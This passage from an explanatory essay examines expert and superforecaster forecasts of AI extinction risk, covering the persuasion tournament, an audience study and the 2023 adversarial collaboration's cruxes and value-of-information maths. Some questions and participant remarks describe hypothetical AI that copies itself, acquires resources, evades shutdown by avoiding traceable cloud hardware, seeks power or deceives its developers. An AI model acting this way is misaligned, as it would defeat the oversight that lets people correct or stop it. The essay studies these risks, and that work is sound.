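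The method also lets forecasters win without working carefully. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy forecaster would say zero, one who did a quick search would say 100 million, and one who built a serious model would say 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by working harder. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works carefully, and if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

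For AI extinction, the second condition is very doubtful. Experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates after months of thought, so a participant could not assume that what careful people would say was close to the truth. A participant who thought the others were biased would also have scored best by predicting their biased answer. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers can choose forecasters whose records show little bias, but no such records exist for events 78 years away.

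Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters. The experiment shows that people make an effort when their target is a panel known to be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence about two groups who serve as each other's target and may share the same mistakes.

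Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, complained in a 2023 post, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that the scoring created an incentive for groupthink and perhaps discouraged participants from using evidence that is hard to explain to others. Asking for personal forecasts separately should have reduced this pressure, since participants could report an unusual opinion and still predict the majority correctly. But the reciprocal score didn't reward unusual opinions that were right. McCluskey also thought the incentives were weak enough that a wish to be accurate, or dogmatism, might have mattered more.

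### What the two groups predicted

The table shows the final median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

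Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more fearful about everything. Researchers can estimate this risk from a long record of past events, but they have no such record for AI.

The groups also differed little about what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed far more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

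In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, which is also the subject of the bootstrapping dispute. Some teams justified low forecasts by arguing that AI systems may help with AI safety. Others expected safety research to fall behind, or thought people would get only a few attempts at aligning a powerful system. These were a few arguments among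 dozens, so nobody can tell from the forecasts how much influence they had.

The two groups agreed more about which risks to prioritize than about how likely the risks were. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How far they moved

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them slightly further from the experts' position. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

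Karger called persuasion "largely a wash". The experts may have changed their forecasts in response to arguments, that year's news, or both, and Karger distrusted the statistical test that made the change look significant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views.

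Convergence did not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. According to McCluskey, forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI experiment converged more than those on most other AI questions, as the AI experts lowered their prediction from $10 billion to $180 million. The discussion probably made the experts' forecast worse. McCluskey himself predicted $12 billion for 2030, and by the middle of 2023 he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model that Anthropic was planning.

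### Why so few people changed their minds

McCluskey put much of the blame on a lack of expertise. He noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though he interacted with only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters took recent AI progress for another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly thought that many participants might never have encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even some of the AI experts might have worked on something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little for even a smart person to absorb the topic.

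One of Alexander's readers answered that the arguments are simple enough for a child to understand and that the participants just found them implausible. Another participant agreed with McCluskey that expertise was shallow, but among the people worried about AI, who in this participant's experience had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticisms of their position. The institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so some teams may have been luckier than others in the experts they got. Either side can also explain the other's stubbornness by saying "they don't know enough", but that explanation predicts nothing until someone measures what people know.

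Both camps have criticised the format. McCluskey counted 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought discussion had sharply diminishing returns after about two weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Participants argued in comment threads rather than in conversation, and many were tired by the time the organisers merged the teams. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. On the question about AI extinction, McCluskey counted 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. He suspected that this created mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position, which would fit the direction in which the medians moved.

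The quality of the debate varied too. Karger recalled experts who based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Such exchanges were unproductive. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised the forecast. One expert remembers persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates this way. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with 22 participants, covered in the next section, to test whether better engagement would help.

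Another explanation is who chose to sign up. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried than AI researchers in general. But selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Selection can explain the initial gap but not why it persisted.

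Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts are too long-range for them to be embarrassed by being wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely expected AI to remain fairly harmless for years and then become dangerous would make the same short-run and long-run forecasts.

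### An experiment with an audience

If familiarity with the arguments makes people hard to persuade, newcomers should be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small test of this. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections and questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

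Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they had heard about the topic before (one person had heard nothing and does not appear in the table):

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
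| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' figures are based on two people who lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a trend. The pattern across the other groups is clearer. It was absent before the event, when people's estimates did not depend significantly on how much they already knew.

The experts may have kept their estimates because they were closed-minded or because they had already considered the arguments. Even a perfectly open-minded expert would not change an estimate after hearing a familiar argument again, since it provides no new evidence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to present experts with an argument that is new to them.

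The movement among newcomers does not show that they became more accurate either. They also became more confident, after hearing mainly one side from a speaker who had written the book and helped to write the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend an event with a provocative title and may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. The study had no comparison group. If researchers randomly assigned people to hear either Soares or an equally good sceptic, and both audiences moved towards their speaker, the result would be stronger evidence about persuasion than about AI.

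### How fragile the small numbers are

The organisers also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again after showing them the probabilities of some rare events, such as the chance that lightning kills a given person (about 1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

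That is a drop by a factor of 600,000, even though nobody had offered any argument about AI. When the organisers removed the lowest of the example probabilities, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. In September 2024 Karger said that nobody had yet tried this on the superforecasters or experts, who are more used to thinking in probabilities. Until someone does, the figures of 3% and 0.38% are better evidence of which group worries more than of how large either group's risk estimate really is.

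### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in total, presumably treating different dates as separate questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

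Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
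| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. But they are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models produced all of them. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

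On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they expected more change. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The two groups' similar overall accuracy hides the fact that the experts were better at forecasting AI.

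Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

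### From near questions to distant ones

The organisers had hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants did not agree on whether AI risk was high or low. If they had, that would have been a reason to trust their estimates.

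Part of the reason is that the worried and the unworried had made similar short-term forecasts, so even a perfect scoring system could hardly separate them. Karger had expected this, because it is hard to tell at the start of a curve whether it will stay flat or rise sharply. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress do not settle the disagreement either. Judging by the survey after the tournament, a superforecaster who concluded from them that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction risk to about 1%, still well below the experts' original 3%.

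Another way to choose between the groups is by reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people. Hadshar warns against giving this result much weight. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

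A tournament can show where two groups disagree and which has the better record on questions that have resolved. If researchers keep the forecasts from every stage, it can also reveal when forecasters agreed out of tiredness or peer pressure. To show who is right about a distant event, it also needs nearer-term questions on which the groups disagree because of their theories about that event, and this tournament had few of them. The next large set of questions is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

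Waiting until 2100 would do little to settle which group to trust. If AI has caused human extinction by then, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it has not, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The likelihood ratio is 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour, so an observer who began with equal trust in both groups would end up trusting the superforecasters 50.7% and the experts 49.3%.

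## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what would change their minds and look for it together. It brought together 22 people over a single dispute to see whether closer engagement would achieve more than the tournament had. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. The paper also presents a way to calculate how much the answer to a question would change someone's mind. The version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), has a subtitle that refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls".

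### Two camps and eight weeks

Eleven of the participants were skeptics. In the tournament they had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

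The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other camp. On each call, both participants had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

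Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into "flash" questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers used these answers and each participant's overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

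### How far the camps moved

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another had looked into how often species died out after humans arrived and found the record less bleak than expected. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One of the five had noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died long afterwards.

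Much of the movement therefore came from the news or from a closer reading of the question. Nobody knows how far 22 similar people would have moved if they had only followed the news for eight weeks, because the study had no such comparison group.

The study weakens one explanation for the tournament's result, that the two sides had not understood each other. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The arguments each camp listed for the other largely matched those the other listed for itself. Both camps knew, for example, that skeptics think it is very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to solve alignment.

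Neither group described the other's arguments completely. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' account omitted the concerned group's first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The concerned group's account omitted the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon, an argument that turned out to matter a great deal. People can also list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

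The report describes a recorded call between two participants, whom it calls Wesley and Blake. Wesley, who was concerned about AI risk, compared AI progress to a car with a stuck accelerator. He could not say exactly how the driver would die but was fairly sure the car would crash. Blake, a skeptic, might have accepted that it would crash at some point, but thought that a forecast for 2100 meant predicting a crash on a very short stretch of road. Blake argued that the world is complicated and that complications take time. Wesley asked why complexity would make people safe. If they can't predict what will happen, why should they be fine in 99% of the outcomes they haven't thought of? By the end, the two had found that they expected different things by default, but Wesley still could not see how Blake had arrived at an estimate of one in a thousand.

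### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by their value of information, a number that combines how likely an event is with how much it would change a person's mind. The value is low if the event is very unlikely or would not change the person's mind.

It is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is. For a yes-or-no question to which someone gives probability *p*, the entropy is

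H = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the person is certain and highest when they put the chance at 50%. If U is the ultimate question and C the crux, the value of information is

H(U) − P(C) × H(U|C) − P(not C) × H(U|not C)

This is the person's uncertainty now, minus the uncertainty they expect to have on average after learning the answer to the crux.

In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 28%.

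1. If AI does not do this, Alice's estimate must fall to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.
2. In base-10 logarithms, Alice's entropy is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 at 28% and 0.1887 at 15.7%.
3. The value of information is 0.2173 − 0.35 × 0.2575 − 0.65 × 0.1887, or about 0.0045.

A "yes" would leave Alice more uncertain than before, since 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is, so the gain comes from a "no", which is more likely.

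The most Alice could learn from any question is 0.2173, the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux is worth about 2% of that, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions. By comparison, in the house example from the beginning, a survey for damp would be worth 47% of the maximum to Anna and 35% to Ben.

The percentage is also fairer to the skeptics than the raw number, because someone at 0.1% has so little uncertainty that even the oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to them, about 70 times less than to someone at 25%.

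### A limit on expected changes of mind

A consistent person's estimate of the risk today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expected to become more worried on average, they should already be more worried.

Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% sees a 20% chance that their estimate will reach 1% by 2030. Even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, its expected value would be 0.2%, when it should equal today's 0.1%. The chance of reaching 1% can be at most 10%, and only if the estimate otherwise falls to zero. In general, nobody can coherently give more than a one in *k* chance that their estimate will grow *k*-fold.

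One skeptic ran into this rule during a call. The skeptic suggested that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The skeptic then thought that the forecast might already be too low, and that it should perhaps be ten times higher.

A skeptic who expects to learn little by 2030 may still be willing to change their mind. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of AI risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an evaluator had found that AI models can replicate on their own and evade shutdown. But that skeptic thought such a finding only 1% likely.

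Participants were mostly consistent in this sense. Of 647 sets of forecasts, six were still impossible after the organisers asked for corrections. The organisers dropped those six, along with seven others that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

### What would change each camp's mind

The table shows what each camp expected about seven events and how each event would affect the camp's estimate of the risk. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

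| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
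| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
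| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

The researchers in the first row are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Of all the questions due by 2030, this one had the highest value of information for the concerned group, at 2.4% of the maximum. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters had the highest value, at 1.15%. The best question for an individual participant was often worth more, with a median of about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and nearly 10% among the skeptics.

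Apart from these two questions about peers, the camps cared about different things. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment. A theoretical solution that experts accept would have cut its median estimate to 2%, but would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate. Skeptics looked for concrete events, and their other leading cruxes included whether AI would swing a democratic election on its own and whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power.

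Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either camp. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. In this study, these subjects did not separate those who fear a catastrophe from those who don't, though people argue about them a great deal. Some of the questions may have had no value only because they were badly worded. For instance, both camps thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about published demonstrations of this had no value, partly because participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce.

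One question with a later date, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, mattered far more to the concerned group and was worth 8.9% of the maximum. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than any skeptic. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both camps, it would have made ten people more worried and eight less worried, while four would not have changed their estimate.

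Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned camp, show why. Vincent would have moved to 60%, because Vincent expected AI useful enough to transform the economy to have a lot in common with AI that could end the world. Stella would have gone down to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, and growth on that scale would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

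### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. A question can be very informative to one person without narrowing that gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by calculating how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, then adding the two amounts. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer. A crux is convergent if this value is positive and divergent if it is negative.

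The best convergent crux was the one about replication and shutdown. Blake and Yael, who was concerned, were the median pair for this question on the report's percentage scale:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The calculation needs a single probability, so it uses a kind of average of the two, about 22%. The expected disagreement then falls by about 5%, which the report translates into a gap that shrinks from 22.7 points to 21.5. (Averaging the gaps in percentage points directly gives 21.7.)

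A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake in percentage points, because Yael would react much more strongly. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing, since Yael would then be less worried. Because of the limit on coherent updating, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points by Yael's own probabilities. The expected gap narrows in the calculation only because Blake thinks the reassuring outcome is more likely than Yael does.

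A convergent crux therefore needs two people who disagree about how likely the event is. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. Answering the same question would remove 23% of their disagreement. This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and the next most common one was best for only seven.

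Even on this question, some people would have moved in unexpected directions. Ume, who was concerned, would have dropped from 60% to 3% after a positive finding. Ume thought evaluators were unlikely to give such a powerful system the chance to show its abilities, and that if a system did show them and nothing terrible followed, it was probably aligned. Kim, a skeptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that nobody could track down.

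The most divergent crux was whether five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of AI risk. Riley, who started at 30%, would have dropped to 15% if they did and risen to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would not have moved either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows by about 10%.

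### Peers as cruxes

Both camps' best question for 2030 was whether people they already trust would change their minds. Members of each camp may simply defer to their peers, or they may think that whatever happened by then to change their peers' minds would convince them too. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely but did not test it.

Gus, a skeptic, said that any reaction to the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed their minds. Both his answer and the indifference to the other camp's experts fit the second explanation, since someone who thinks a group reasons badly now may see its change of mind as more bad reasoning. But loyalty to one's own side would produce the same pattern. Riley's estimate would have halved exactly when the researchers' did, as it would under pure deference.

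The difference affects how a dispute could be resolved. If people defer to their peers, convincing a few respected researchers would persuade many others, whether or not those researchers are right. If people treat their peers' opinions only as a sign of new evidence, the crux stands in for a discovery that nobody has described, so nobody can design an experiment to look for it. An interviewer could try to distinguish the two by asking participants to imagine that they had already seen all the evidence their peers had. Participants who treat peers' opinions only as a sign of evidence should then give those opinions little further weight.

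### Disagreement about timing

The camps were much closer on whether AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics.

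A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being caused by AI.

| When one of the outcomes first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

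The skeptics worry mostly about the period after 2100, which helps explain why they would learn so little from events before 2030. They expect a delay because some important tasks may still need humans for a long time, robots may lag behind software, and societies may decide not to use powerful systems widely.

Timing does not explain the whole disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%. These are closer than their medians for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

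### The 2030 questions in December 2026

Most of these questions can be answered "yes" before 2030, but not "no". Some cannot be answered either way until 2030, such as the one about superforecasters, which depends on a new survey of the tournament's participants that year.

The condition in the mathematics question has very probably been met. The question requires AI to be "responsible for" a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Strictly speaking, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that someone found the key pieces of the proof by prompting an AI system.

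The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. On its own, the result favours the skeptics by a factor of two, the same factor by which the Olympiad gold medal favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano. But it should change hardly anyone's estimate of the risk. The participants' own forecasts implied that its informational value was about 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. Any participants who became much more worried in November 2026 reacted more strongly than they had predicted.

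The coding question is harder to judge. It requires an AI that can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", with the details taken from Metaculus. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but that alone does not settle the question, because developers can merge code with bugs and fix it later. Both camps expected a "yes", so that result would not help much in deciding which of them to trust.

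The replication question has the most demanding wording. ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project must conclude that the most advanced models can do all of the following, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it:

- devise effective strategies for replicating on their own
- acquire resources effectively
- evade attempts to deactivate them "in the wild"

A report that a model can break into computers or copy itself to another machine would not be enough, because two concerned participants thought evading shutdown was the hardest part. One of them, Zoe, pointed out that people could use cloud servers' records to trace the copies, so a model would have to find other hardware. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post made a similar point about frontier models, which run on specialised equipment.

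The wording could also produce a misleading "yes" or a misleading "no". One skeptic thought that models might meet the criteria in an underwhelming way, and another thought that safety organisations have an incentive to announce that models have met them. If Ume is right, evaluators may never run a sufficiently open test on the most capable models, and a "no" in 2030 would be less reassuring than the forecasts imply.

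The concerned group's favourite question has a different weakness. It does not include what the five researchers believed in 2023, so the answer depends on whether they say their estimates have halved. A large change of mind by anyone else, such as David Dalrymple's, does not count.

Outsiders can't check whether participants have since changed their minds as they predicted, because the institute published the forecasts under aliases. The study itself contains one early check. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet within weeks three of them had lowered their estimates because of the political response to AI, one by half. This isn't a strict contradiction, since general political attention differs from a specific law. Still, people may be poor at predicting what will change their minds, and both of the study's measures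 rely on those predictions being accurate.

### Limits and criticisms

Each camp had only eleven people, so a different eleven might have ranked the cruxes differently. To estimate how much the rankings could vary, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from the participants, with some people appearing more than once. The concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, and much of the order below it was noise. The organisers had also picked people for their disagreement and their willingness to cooperate, so the size of the gap between the camps doesn't show how much AI researchers in general disagree.

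The ten-minute forecasts are especially fragile. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate if the disasters did not happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Disasters might be evidence that AI is dangerous, or might frighten governments into acting in time, and ten minutes may not be enough to think of both.

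Participants also revised their overall estimates during the study, which complicates the data that the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* makes public. The same person may therefore have started from a different figure for each crux. No one forecast what they would think if several surprising events happened together, and a person unmoved by any one of five events might be alarmed if all five happened.

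Another objection is that readers learn little from a bare probability if they can't see the model behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains part of the problem with a die. One side is known to have a star, and up to three others might have one too, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Reporting a single number hides that range. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, and that other mathematical methods can express it better.

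Conditional forecasts partly answer the objection because they reveal some of the model behind a forecast. Overall estimates of about 10% for Stella and 30% for Vincent could not have shown that the two would interpret an economic boom in opposite ways. Written reasons also help, but the flash questions came with very few. Many participants also said that their forecasts were rough guesses, and no one has shown that people can forecast technology well over 77 years. The objection is therefore strongest against the exact rankings of the flash questions.

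Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated its finding that the concerned group puts more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps than the skeptics do. One reader suspected special pleading unless the group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another thought the group had little choice, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

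A third reader accepted that explanation but did not think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader wrote that if such an argument does not persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The reader also thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

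Superforecasters earned their track records mostly on political questions that resolved within two years. Their forecasts of AI progress in the tournament turned out worse than the AI experts'. Their doubts about AI risk therefore deserve some weight, but less than their doubts about an election would.

### How the camps relate to bootstrapping

The institute divided participants by how likely they thought a catastrophe was. It asked no questions about using AI to do alignment research, but a few remarks are closely related.

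Wesley's fears rested almost entirely on two technical problems: how to supervise AI on work that people cannot judge, and how to prevent AI from deceiving its developers. Wesley expected things to go well if researchers solved both, and gave humanity about even odds if they did not. A bootstrapping plan has to solve the same two problems.

Stella explained the drop to 1% in more detail. If people had already learned to control AI systems that make the economy grow by 15% a year, a later system could cause a catastrophe only if the methods that worked on the earlier systems failed on it and the earlier systems couldn't invent better ones. Stella thought this unlikely. Although she was in the concerned camp, her argument is nearly the same as the optimists' case for bootstrapping.

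Blake did not think existing safeguards were sufficient and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Stella's and Blake's comments suggest that Stella was more optimistic about bootstrapping than Blake, the opposite of what one would infer from their camps.

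## Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

The collaboration on AI risk borrowed its method from psychology, where opponents can often run an experiment on the point they dispute. Some adversarial collaborations in psychology ended with both sides agreeing on what had caused the conflict. In others, each side kept its theory after seeing the same results.

### Where the method came from

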